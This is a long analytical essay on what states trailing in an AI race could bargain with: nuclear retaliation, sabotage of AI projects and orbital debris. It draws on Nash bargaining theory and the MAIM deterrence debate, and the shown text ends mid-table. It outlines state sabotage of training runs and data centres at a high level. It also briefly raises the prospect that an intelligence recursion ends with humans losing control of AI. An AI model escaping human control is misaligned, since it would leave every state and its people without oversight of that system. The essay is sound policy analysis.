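# What states that lose an AI race could still bargain with: nuclear deterrence, sabotage and the power to spoil

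## What a losing state could still bargain with

In an AI race, states compete to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals and to turn it into economic and military strength. Companies build most of these systems, but governments buy from them, control their access to computer chips and treat their progress as a matter of national security. The United States and China are the main competitors. Here, the *leader* is the state ahead in AI capability, and a *trailing state* is any state behind it that the leader may come to dominate.

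A state trailing in the AI race might still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, sabotage the leader's AI projects or wreck things that everyone needs. Would these capacities win it a share when states divide up the long-term future, and how large and lasting would that share be? Answering this takes bargaining theory, the history of nuclear strategy and technical guesses about what advanced AI could do to weapons and defences.

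### What losing would mean

An AI race has no finishing line, so a state can lose it to different degrees. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, distinguishes two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, subnuclear dominance, the leader could subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, a strategic monopoly, the leader could also defeat the deterrents, perhaps by finding every missile submarine or shooting down whatever its rivals launched. This is *dominance* in the full sense, which many writers call a decisive strategic advantage.

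The most discussed route to dominance is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all AI research and development and each generation designs the next. It would end in superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards would by default end with humans losing control of the AI. In that case no state would have won and there would be nobody to bargain with, so losing states could bargain for a share only if the leader kept control of what it built.

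The most basic thing at stake for a trailing state is security, meaning whether it keeps its government and its freedom from attack. Territory is next, especially where borders are already disputed. Income is also at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that capable AI agents would turn capital into labour, so a country's economic strength would depend more on its AI systems and stock of chips than on the size of its population. A populous state with few chips could lose much of its current influence, and might want a claim on the output of another country's automated economy.

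Access to space could matter more than any of these in the long run. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and the first state to build industry in space could outgrow all those that stayed on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but no state has yet been both strong enough to ignore it and rich enough to gain much by doing so.

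Last, there is a say in which values shape the far future: which forms of government survive, what rules bind AI systems, and what people use those resources for. Anthropic, an American AI developer and so an interested party, argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading political systems can shape the rules and norms for AI. These early choices might be hard to undo. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a first mover's advantage could last for years or indefinitely, and that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

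### Three capacities to do harm

Nuclear retaliation is the most familiar of the three capacities. A submarine that stays hidden through a surprise attack can then fire its missiles at the attacker's cities. Strategists call this ability a *second-strike capability*.

Sabotage of AI projects is a newer bargaining tool than nuclear deterrence. A hostile intelligence service could, for example, break into a data centre and quietly corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Cruder methods go as far as missile strikes on the building.

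Damage to shared goods means harm to things that many states use and none owns, such as orbits. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, which left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. A state that set out to create debris on a much larger scale could make the lower orbits unusable for years for everyone, including itself.

All three are forms of *spoiler capacity*, the ability to make things worse for others if there is no deal, usually while also harming oneself. A nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed leader would probably lead to the attacker's own destruction, while a covert cyberattack may do the attacker little harm and be deniable. Debris in orbit does the most harm to whichever state relies most on satellites, probably the leader. Sabotage is most useful before the leader has built the system that gives it dominance, while a nuclear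 arsenal keeps its value afterwards unless that system can neutralise it.

### Threats and the no-agreement outcome

*Deterrence* means using threats to prevent an act, while *compellence*, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means using them to force one. A trailing state practises deterrence if it threatens nuclear retaliation against any invader, and compellence if it threatens the same retaliation unless the leading state hands over a tenth of the income from its automated factories.

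Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A deterred state can do nothing and pretend it never meant to attack, whereas a compelled one has to give something up in public, by a deadline, without knowing whether another demand will follow. Both kinds of threat depend on *credibility*, which is how strongly the target believes the other side would carry out the threat. A leader may well believe that a country would fire its missiles if invaded, but doubt that any government would invite its own destruction over a share of factory income.

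Much therefore depends on what the trailing state already has. It needs deterrence to keep its own territory, but compellence to get a new share of income or space. If an earlier agreement granted that share, the state needs only deterrence to protect it.

The value of a threat in a negotiation depends on the *no-agreement outcome*, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. If a woman selling a used car can't agree on a price with a buyer, she can sell it to a dealer for $8,000, and the buyer can get an equally good car elsewhere for $10,000. Any price between those two leaves both better off than no agreement, and if they split the difference, the price is $9,000.

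The seller can improve her position in two ways. She might find another dealer who pays $9,000, which raises what she gets without a deal. Or she might get the buyer's alternative taken off the market, so that the next cheapest car costs him $11,000. If they still split the difference, the price rises to $9,500 in either case. But if the talks collapse, she gets $9,000 from the better dealer, whereas removing the buyer's alternative leaves her with only $8,000 and him paying $11,000 for another car. John Nash's theory of bargaining formalizes this reasoning, including the case in which each side chooses its threats beforehand.

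The same two effects are easy to confuse when the parties are states, because one weapon can have both. If the leader believes an invasion would bring nuclear retaliation, it does not invade, and the trailing state keeps its territory and government without any agreement. This deterrent raises the trailing state's *bargaining floor*, the payoff it can secure alone and therefore the least it has reason to accept in a settlement. It does not give the state a claim on anything outside its borders, so the leader could leave it in peace and still take the rest of the solar system.

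If the trailing state instead uses the same submarine to demand a share of the leader's gains, the threat leaves the leader worse off if there is no agreement, and the trailing state even worse off if the leader would retaliate in kind. Sabotage also mainly affects the leader, by delaying it. It protects the saboteur only if the delay prevents dominance or gives the saboteur time to catch up, while filling the lower orbits with debris protects nobody.

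The leading state can ignore a rival that is merely well defended, but a rival able to hurt it gives it a reason to make concessions, and equally a reason to disarm that rival before concessions become necessary.

### Who leads and who trails in late 2026

The United States leads, and most estimates that measure the gap in time put China a little more than half a year behind. Using data through December 2025, the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI later rated GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai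 released in June, as similar to an OpenAI model from the previous December, a lag of about six months.

CAISI is part of the leading state's government, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed a steady gap where CAISI found a widening one. The two disagree more about the trend than about the size of the lead. The latest estimate, in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* from late November, is close to the others. The article cites an Epoch AI figure of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and warns that the gap could grow to nine months.

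Comparisons of raw scores make the lead look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at a record low of 3% by comparing scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Seven weeks later Tom's Hardware reported scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one on a different index, whose makers had just changed their method.

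These figures need not conflict. When the best models already score above 80 out of 100, a test leaves little room for a large lead, and a small difference in score can reflect months of work. The lag in months is more useful for bargaining because it gives a rough idea of how long the leader would have a new capability to itself. But this lag covers only the models that developers have released.

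The lag also varies by field, and it looks large in hacking, which bears directly on sabotage. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 software flaws. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, in which the attacker can run any code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rests on few tests, and a state also has human hackers, whose skill does not depend on the model. Still, a trailing state that used its own AI to sabotage data centres would be attacking systems whose owners had better AI for finding the flaws first.

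China's position also depends on American technology, and the United States can partly cut off its access. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. On computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind. *Distillation*, which means training one model on the recorded answers of a stronger one, closes roughly half of that gap. Much of China's hardware is also American, whether bought, smuggled or rented abroad, and Chinese production is far from replacing it. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

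A six-month lead is far from dominance and would hardly make China a loser by itself. It matters because of what might happen if an intelligence recursion began during those months. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of AI development into a year. At that rate, a leader with a six-month start would make five years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, before its rival reached the leader's starting point. Nobody knows whether such a speed-up is possible, or whether the rival could keep copying during it.

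Every other country is further back. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) argues that only the United States and China compete for the frontier, while all other states choose whom to depend on. Späth adds that these states can still get AI good enough for their strategic needs, because models that anyone may download have regularly come within months of the best ones. Russia, Britain, France and India are all in this position. Their access lasts only as long as somebody keeps publishing such models.

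States rank quite differently in nuclear strength than in AI. Nine have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed it. The United States leads in AI, and the other eight trail it. Russia has no company at the AI frontier, but its nuclear arsenal is about as large as the American one. Britain's submarines carry missiles that the United States builds and helps to maintain, so they would be awkward to use in bargaining with Washington.

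Germany, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on America's promise to defend them, which would not protect them from America itself. Brazil, Indonesia and most other countries have neither nuclear weapons nor such a promise. A few non-nuclear states can withhold something the leader needs. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that builds the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan is central to producing AI chips. That leverage would shrink once the leader's own AI could design and build replacements.

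### Three views of what the losers' threats are worth

Writers disagree about how much these capacities would matter if one state began to pull far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that rivals can stop a would-be winner in advance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Another view is that a surviving nuclear arsenal guarantees the loser a minimum even if sabotage fails, because no leading state would risk its own cities to take it away. A third view, which contradicts both, is that a sufficiently dominant state could protect its projects and neutralise its rivals' missiles, leaving the losers with whatever it chose to give them.

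## How threats change a division in bargaining theory

Judging these views requires a theory of how the division bargainers agree on depends on what each would get without an agreement. Most later work builds on two papers by the mathematician John Nash, one about bargainers who can only walk away and one about bargainers who can also hurt each other.

### Bargaining without threats

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain from more than one way of cooperating. He assumed that both are highly rational, are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He measured outcomes in *utility*, a number for how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, based on the gambles the person would take. If someone likes a car exactly as much as a coin toss between a house (utility 10) and nothing (utility 0), the car has a utility of 5.

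Nash then laid down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. It should not depend on the units used to measure utility, since these are arbitrary. The two sides should not settle on one deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. And if they would choose a deal from a wide range of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

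Only one rule meets all these conditions. It selects the deal that maximizes (u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2), where d1 and d2 are what the two sides get without an agreement, and u1 and u2 are what they get from the deal. This deal is called the *Nash bargaining solution*.

In his proof, Nash sets both no-agreement utilities at 0 and picks the units so that the deal with the largest product of utilities gives each side 1. No deal can then be worth more than 2 in total, because a lottery between it and the first deal would have a larger product. Nash next considers a wider, symmetrical set of options that contains all the real ones and still offers no total above 2. The two sides must choose the deal that gives each of them 1 from this set, because their positions are alike and no other deal is better for both. Removing the imaginary options does not change their choice, so the same deal also solves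 the original problem.

The rule becomes simpler if the two sides are dividing a total S that they can share out like money and that each values unit for unit. Their gains over the no-agreement outcome then always add up to S − d1 − d2. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each side gets its no-agreement payoff plus half of what the deal adds:

Side 1's share = (S + d1 − d2) / 2

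Suppose a deal between the leader and a trailing state would be worth 100 units in total, in income, access to space or anything else they can transfer. Without a deal, the leader expects 80 units and the trailing state 5, and the other 15 are lost to arms, guards and delay. A deal saves those 15 units, and Nash's solution splits them equally. Each side gains 7.5, so the leader gets 87.5 and the trailing state 12.5. The other 85 units are divided according to what each side expected without a deal.

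The equal split of the gains does not depend much on Nash's conditions. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced some of them and obtained the main rival rule, under which each side gains in proportion to the most it could hope for. When the total is divisible, each side could hope for the whole 15, so this rule also splits the gains equally. The economist Rasmusen gives a simpler reason to expect equal gains. The side due the bigger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough.

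### Bargaining with threats

The 1950 paper covers only situations in which neither side can affect the other without its consent, so it does not cover a state that can sabotage its rival's data centres. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to such cases with *variable threats*. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail. Each then learns the other's threat and makes a demand. If the demands can both be met, each side gets what it asked for under an enforceable agreement. If they cannot, both sides carry out their threats, even if they now regret having made them.

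The demand stage alone allows more than one division. The trailing state does best to demand 40 if the leader is certain to demand 60, but only 10 if the leader is certain to demand 90. Nash therefore made the two sides slightly unsure which pairs of demands would be compatible. Asking for more then brings a larger share if the demands are compatible, but raises the risk that they are not, in which case the side with more to gain from a deal loses more. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. In a 1950 RAND paper with the same title as the 1953 paper, Nash had explained that he could reach the solution either through this kind of model or, as before, from general conditions.

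S is fixed in the share formula, so a threat affects the shares only through the difference between d1 and d2. The leader picks the threat that makes this difference as large as possible, while the trailing state tries to make it small. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) point out in *Cooperative strategic games* that this makes the choice of threats a zero-sum contest, although both sides want a deal.

The trailing state can get a larger share if it has a way to sabotage the leader's AI projects. If talks fail and it carries out the attack, the leader is left with 40 instead of 80, and the trailing state with 0 instead of 5, because the attack is expensive and invites a response. The leader's share becomes (100 + 40 − 0) / 2 = 70, and the trailing state gets 30. The threat raises the trailing state's share by 17.5 units without an attack.

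The trailing state gains half the difference between the harm its threat would do to the leader (40) and to itself (5). A threat that would hurt both sides equally would therefore gain nothing. If the trailing state instead threatened a war that would do 60 units of harm to the leader and 65 to itself, it would end up with 10, less than if it had made no threat. The leader can also make threats. If it answered the sabotage threat by threatening an embargo that would do another 10 units of harm to the trailing state and 4 to itself, it would win back 3 units, for a split of 73 to 27.

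Kohlberg and Neyman use a small game to show how a threat's harm to the player who makes it affects the division. If each player does what is best for itself, player 1 gets 1 unit and player 2 gets 5. But player 1 can also leave both with nothing. With this threat, Nash's theory gives them 3 each. If carrying out the threat might leave player 1 with a loss of 1 unit, its share drops to 2.5, although it never has to carry the threat out. An older measure of bargaining power, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, gives player 1 a share of 3.5 in both versions of the game, because it ignores the harm a threat would do to the player who makes it. Most of the trailing states' threats would hurt the states themselves, so Nash's approach fits their situation better.

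If a nuclear war would leave both sides with nothing, their no-agreement payoffs are equal and the formula entitles the trailing state to 50. Its position is strong because it had only 5 units to lose, while the leader had 80. The result assumes that the leader believes the threat, which is doubtful when carrying it out would destroy the state that made it. It also counts the trailing state's destruction as a loss of 5 units, as if its people's lives had no value beyond their share of the goods.

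The assumption that each side values every unit the same, however many it already has, also favours the trailing state. A poor state may care far more about its first few units than about later ones. Suppose its utility rises with the square root of its share, so that it needs four times as much to be twice as well off. With the same sabotage threat, the division that maximises the product of gains now gives it 20 units instead of 30. The leader knows that a state that badly needs a modest settlement has more reason to accept one than to risk getting nothing.

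### Doubtful threats, and the cost of making them

Nash's binding threats are certain to be carried out if talks fail, but a leader may doubt that the trailing state would go through with its sabotage. Let p be the probability that both sides assign to the sabotage if talks fail. The expected no-agreement payoffs are then 80 − 40p for the leader and 5 − 5p for the trailing state, which gets a share of 12.5 + 17.5p in a deal. That share is 16 if p is 0.2 and 21.25 if p is 0.5. Even a threat that the leader thinks unlikely to be carried out raises the trailing state's share, because the possible damage is large.

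Suppose instead that the doubt is about whether an attack would work. The trailing state would certainly attack, but it has only an even chance of success and would suffer the full losses either way. The expected payoffs are then 60 for the leading state and 0 for the trailing state, whose share is 20. That is slightly less than it would get from a half-believed threat that was certain to work, because it must also expect losses from attacks that fail.

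So far the trailing state has had its sabotage capacity for free. Suppose instead that it must build one, and that spending x units lowers the leader's no-agreement payoff by 40x / (x + 5), with no further cost when the time comes to use it. Spending 5 units puts 20 units of the leader's payoff at risk, spending 15 units puts 30 at risk, and no amount of money reaches the full 40. The trailing state's share rises by half of the damage it can threaten, so its net gain is:

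20x / (x + 5) − x

The trailing state's net gain is largest when x is 5, because each unit spent beyond that adds less than one unit to its share. It spends 5 units and gains 10 units of share, which leaves it 5 units better off. The leader's share falls from 87.5 to 77.5. The two states together have 95 units instead of 100, because the 5 units spent produced only a better bargaining position for the trailing state.

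The leader gains from *hardening*, which means protecting its projects so that attacks would do less damage. Each unit of potential damage it removes gains it half a unit in the settlement, even if nobody would ever have attacked. Suppose hardening halves the damage the trailing state could do at any given level of spending. The trailing state then does best to spend only about 2 units, which gain it about 3 units of share, and the leader keeps about 7 units that it would otherwise have given up. If hardening cuts the damage by three quarters, building a sabotage capacity never gains the trailing state more than it spends, and the leader keeps all 10 units.

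Hardening can still be a waste for the two states together. If it cost 6 units to halve the damage, the leader would pay, since it would save 7. But the two states would then have spent about 8 units on threats and protection, compared with 5 if the leader had stayed exposed. Both would do better if the leader paid the trailing state 7 units not to build the capacity at all. The trailing state would end up with 19.5 units instead of 17.5, and the leader with 80.5 instead of 77.5. This works only if the leader can check that nobody is building the capacity in secret.

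The function and its numbers are made up, and real sabotage may be much cheaper or much less effective. But a trailing state would have a reason to invest in the ability to do harm whenever a unit of spending let it threaten more than two units of damage to the leader, and the leader would have a reason to protect itself well before any attack.

### What if nothing forces a state to carry out its threat?

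The weakest assumption in Nash's model is that threats bind. Once talks have failed, sabotage would take the trailing state from 5 down to 0, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat. Standard non-cooperative game theory assumes that each player does what is best for itself at every step, so the leader would ignore such a threat. In Kohlberg and Neyman's small game, player 1 would then be back to 1 unit out of 6.

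Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, replaced the binding threats with reputation. Their two players bargain over many rounds, and how they treat each other in each round affects their payoffs. At any time they can sign an enforceable contract that settles everything from then on. If everyone knows that both players are fully rational, nearly any efficient division is possible. To narrow the prediction, Abreu and Pearce added a small chance that a player is a stubborn type, who sticks to a fixed demand and a fixed way of acting until the other side gives in. One possible stubborn type on each side demands Nash's share and carries out Nash's threat while waiting.

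A rational player can now gain by pretending to be stubborn, and if both pretend, each waits for the other to give way. How long a player will wait depends on how much the player loses by waiting and how much more the player hopes to get.

The units in the sabotage example can be read as yearly amounts. The trailing state demands 30, while the leader holds out for 80. The trailing state keeps up its sabotage during the talks, which leaves the leader with 40 a year and the trailing state with nothing. The leader gives up 30 a year by refusing the 70 it is offered, and the trailing state gives up 20 a year by refusing the 20 it is offered. Each hopes to get 10 more a year.

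The leader loses more by waiting, so it will keep waiting only if it thinks the trailing state is quite likely to give in soon. In Abreu and Pearce's model, the trailing state must give in at a yearly rate of at least three times the interest rate to keep the leader waiting, while the leader must give in at only twice the interest rate to keep the trailing state waiting. Holding firm for a month is therefore stronger evidence of real stubbornness from the trailing state than from the leader. If stubborn types were very rare to begin with, the leader cannot win this contest and almost certainly accepts 70 at the start.

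The result would reverse if the trailing state asked for too much. If it demanded 40 and the leader held out for 70, the leader would lose 20 a year by waiting and the trailing state 30, so the trailing state would give in. In general, Abreu and Pearce find that a player can secure almost exactly Nash's share by asking for it, accepting nothing less and carrying out Nash's threat in the meantime, even against very complicated strategies. They advise choosing an action that hurts the opponent without hurting oneself too much, which also follows from Nash's share formula.

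Nash's answer is more believable for covert sabotage than for nuclear war, because the players in the model do harm during the talks and stop when they sign. Sabotage could work like this, since a state can corrupt one training run after another and stop once it has a deal. But a state cannot fight a nuclear war at a steady yearly rate while it waits for a better offer, so the model gives no reason to expect Nash's share from a nuclear threat.

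The model also requires contracts that both sides can enforce. Abreu and Pearce note that without them, a small chance that a player is a stubborn type no longer determines the outcome, because neither player can promise the other a definite share of the future. A dominant state would face no court that could make it keep such a promise.

The 2007 result also depends on how stubborn players reveal themselves. In that model, they announce their type truthfully at the start, so each side is unsure only whether the other is bluffing. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, let some stubborn types look alike at first. He found that for any beliefs about stubborn types there are other beliefs, with the same total chance of stubbornness but more possible types, under which almost any efficient division can occur, provided each side gets at least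 its bargaining floor. Wolitzky's model is closer to the situation of rival states, because governments often misread each other's red lines.

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, later gave Nash's solution a firmer basis by developing a suggestion Nash had made but not pursued. They add that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated bargaining than in Nash's original game, but they still assume contracts. The shift from 12.5 to 30 is therefore best read as what a well-chosen threat could achieve under good conditions. We can be more confident that such a threat helps the trailing state at all than that it helps by this much.

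### Several trailing states

A leader would have to settle with several trailing states at once. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's theory to any number of players, building on a method that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1963. For every possible group of states, they calculate how far the group's total payoff could exceed that of all the other states if each side acted as a single player. They call this difference the group's threat power. To find a state's share, they average the threat power of the groups it belongs to, first within each group size and then across the sizes. Their solution never gives a state less than its bargaining floor.

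Take a leader that expects 80 without a deal, two trailing states, A and B, that expect 5 each, and a deal worth 100 to the three of them. Sabotage by either A or B would cost the leader 40 and the saboteur 5, and a second attack would add no further damage. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula then gives these shares:

| Who can sabotage the leader | Leader | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 83.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
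| Only A | 65.8 | 25.8 | 8.3 |
| Both A and B | 60 | 20 | 20 |

If B acquires the same capacity for sabotage as A, the leader loses a little more, but A loses too. An attack by either state would do all the damage, so each state's restraint is worth less to the leader when the other might attack anyway. Trailing states therefore have a reason to stop other states from acquiring this capacity, even those that are also on bad terms with the leader.

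Kohlberg and Neyman's examples concern officials who can block economic activity and want bribes. In one, a single regulator must approve or reject many firms' projects all at once, and gets about a quarter of what the projects earn. If two regulators must both agree, they get about 42% between them, and if very many must agree, they get nearly all of it. But if either of two regulators can grant permission alone, they get only about a twelfth between them, because a firm can go to the other.

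Some of the trailing states' capacities resemble a veto of this kind. The lower orbits, for instance, stay usable for the leader only if every state that could fill them with debris holds back. A state that supplies something the leader could also buy elsewhere is more like one of two interchangeable regulators. By this reasoning, the power to wreck shared goods could be worth more in total as more states acquire it, while the power to withhold supplies would be worth less. But a state that ruins an orbit loses its own satellites, while a regulator loses nothing by refusing a permit, so the state's share would be smaller. The leader would also have a strong reason to stop more states from acquiring weapons that could ruin an orbit.

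States that cannot do harm can end up paying those that can. Kohlberg and Neyman describe a game in which two players must make matching choices to produce 2 units for each of three people, while the third person has no choice to make. The first two could refuse to match, leaving everyone with nothing. The solution gives them about 2.2 units each and the bystander about 1.6. A country that relied on satellites but could not threaten anyone else's would be in the bystander's position, and might end up paying both the leader and the spoilers to keep the orbits usable.

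These many-sided results are less secure than the two-sided ones, because they assume that every group of states could agree on a joint threat and carry it out. Economists also disagree about how a group's threats should count. Ray and Vohra (2024) require the final deal to give each group at least what it could obtain by acting together, but they do not subtract the group's threat from everyone's payoffs, as Nash's product does. On this approach, a group's threat changes nothing if the deal would give the group that much anyway.

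## The view that rivals can stop a winner by sabotage

A trailing state has little reason to carry out a sabotage threat that would only leave it worse off. But it may prefer a risky attack to waiting if the leader is about to gain complete power over it. Hendrycks and colleagues based their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this possibility. The proposal applies to any pair of rivals, though most of the debate since its publication in March 2025 has been about the United States and China.

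### Why a leader might hold back

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it does, it can develop weapons they have no defence against, and if it doesn't, the system threatens every country, including the one that built it. The rivals can therefore decide to stop the project without knowing which will happen. They will threaten to disable it and, if the threat fails, try to do so. A leading state that expects this has little reason to start the project.

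In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the proposal's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia, for example, would take any comfort from a promise by the United States to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

Even a small lead could set off this reaction. In a speech reported by Fortune (2025), Schmidt imagined a competitor about six months behind the United States, which is close to current estimates of China's lag. He argued that if AI progress then became so steep that the competitor could never catch up, it would have to consider bombing the American data centres. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues advise the United States against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, a government crash programme like the one that produced the first atomic bomb. They expect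 it would provoke China into attacking the project.

### The escalation ladder

An attack meant to disable a rival's AI project is called a *maiming attack*. Hendrycks and colleagues rank the options by severity, from spying to war. Espionage shows the trailing state what the leader is building and where, but does no damage in itself. Next comes covert sabotage of training runs by insiders or hackers, which the leader may mistake for a technical failure. An open cyberattack, for instance on a data centre's power supply, does more damage but is harder to deny. Missile strikes on data centres are a last resort short of wider hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

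The trailing state has options between doing nothing and starting a war. It can begin with a small attack, see whether the leader slows down, and offer to negotiate before doing anything worse. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the leader learns from these early steps how seriously its rival takes the project, which it might not learn from words alone.

Theft could have a similar effect. In a comment on a critical post by the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, a defender of the proposal wrote that stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. It is also the only kind that improves the trailing state's own AI.

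### Could the leader protect its project?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could not shield its project in time to make these threats largely ineffective. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings that are too large and hot to bury easily. Putting them underground would add years to construction and take money away from chips, and insiders and hackers could still reach the computers. Hendrycks and Khoja also call security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and point out that the supply chains for the best chips are easy to disrupt for months or years.

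This argument can hold even if good defences are possible. The United States has only a short lead at present, and it might no longer be ahead after the several years it would take to move its data centres underground. It would also have to avoid attack during construction, when a rival that saw the bunkers going up would know that its time to act was running out.

Whether rivals could see and hit a project in time is a technical question. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could see enough.

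### Measures to steady the standoff

Nervous governments that sabotage each other's data centres could easily end up at war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose several measures to make the standoff safer.

States would discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that a government whose training run had just failed would not mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war. They would build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and do less damage to other infrastructure. They would avoid hardening these sites against attack.

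The leading state could improve its share in a settlement by hardening its AI sites against sabotage. The argument for leaving them exposed is that rivals can then stop a project with milder methods than missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over a race, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

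Under the other measures, states would let each other see more of what their AI projects were doing, and AI systems could help inspect data centres. An inspecting system might check whether a project was keeping to an agreement without reporting anything else it saw, which would make inspections easier to accept for a leading state that feared theft. With good inspections, a trailing state would not have to rely on its spies, or attack merely because it feared the worst.

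Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would delay destabilising projects for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify. They think deterrence would also make governments more willing to accept inspections, because the alternative would be constant spying and sabotage.

### Does MAIM already describe the world?

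Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will disable AI projects that threaten them, and call MAIM the default regime. They also recommend that states uphold and stabilise this regime, although they deny that they are calling for attacks. Either the prediction or the recommendation could be right without the other, because states might follow a regime that is too dangerous to support or fail to uphold one that is worth supporting.

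Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two claims. The essay, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) republished, uses ASI as short for artificial superintelligence. It takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and divides the prediction into three premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. Delaney gives this about 70%.
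2. China then attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months. Delaney gives this about 60%.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. Delaney gives this about 60% too.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The estimates are one researcher's rough judgements, but they show that someone can think each step of the argument is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

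Delaney accepts the first premise mainly because a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did the research. China would probably notice, because it watches American AI closely and the change would take months or years. But many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, and if they are wrong, the country could be caught off guard. China's nuclear weapons might also protect it from a superintelligent rival, in which case it would have less reason to attack.

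The second premise depends on how much China fears the American response. China could begin with cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other, but a missile strike would be a much bigger step. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles seem unable to deliver a strike that the United States would know was conventional. China might also decide not to attack because it expected to catch up anyway, by stealing or copying American models.

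As for the third, Delaney thinks that most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world. The United States would also find it easier to back down if China slowed its own AI development in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, since many of its "final warnings" came to nothing, or they might refuse to negotiate for fear of looking weak.

Because the second premise requires actual attacks, the 25% estimate leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which China's threat is so convincing that the United States never starts a dangerous project. However, the same figures imply a probability of about 17% that China delays the American project and the United States refuses to back down. China would then gain at least six months, roughly its present lag, but at a high risk of war.

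The recommendation also depends on values. Delaney compares a nuclear war that began with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown that leads to a future shared between the two countries, and an American race to superintelligence that leads to a future dominated by the United States. A slowdown looks better the more likely it is that researchers could use the extra time to make superintelligence safe. But someone who strongly prefers an American-led future, or who thinks sabotage would probably lead to nuclear war, might reasonably oppose MAIM. Supporters of MAIM would want to leave data centres exposed, while opponents would want to harden them and threaten severe retaliation for any attack.

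### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other would destroy it in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They concluded that MAIM fails four of them and that the other three are uncertain.

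| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for something else | Fails: AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly calls for an attack |
| A visible threat | States can see missiles coming | Fails: projects may be hidden, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI system can do |
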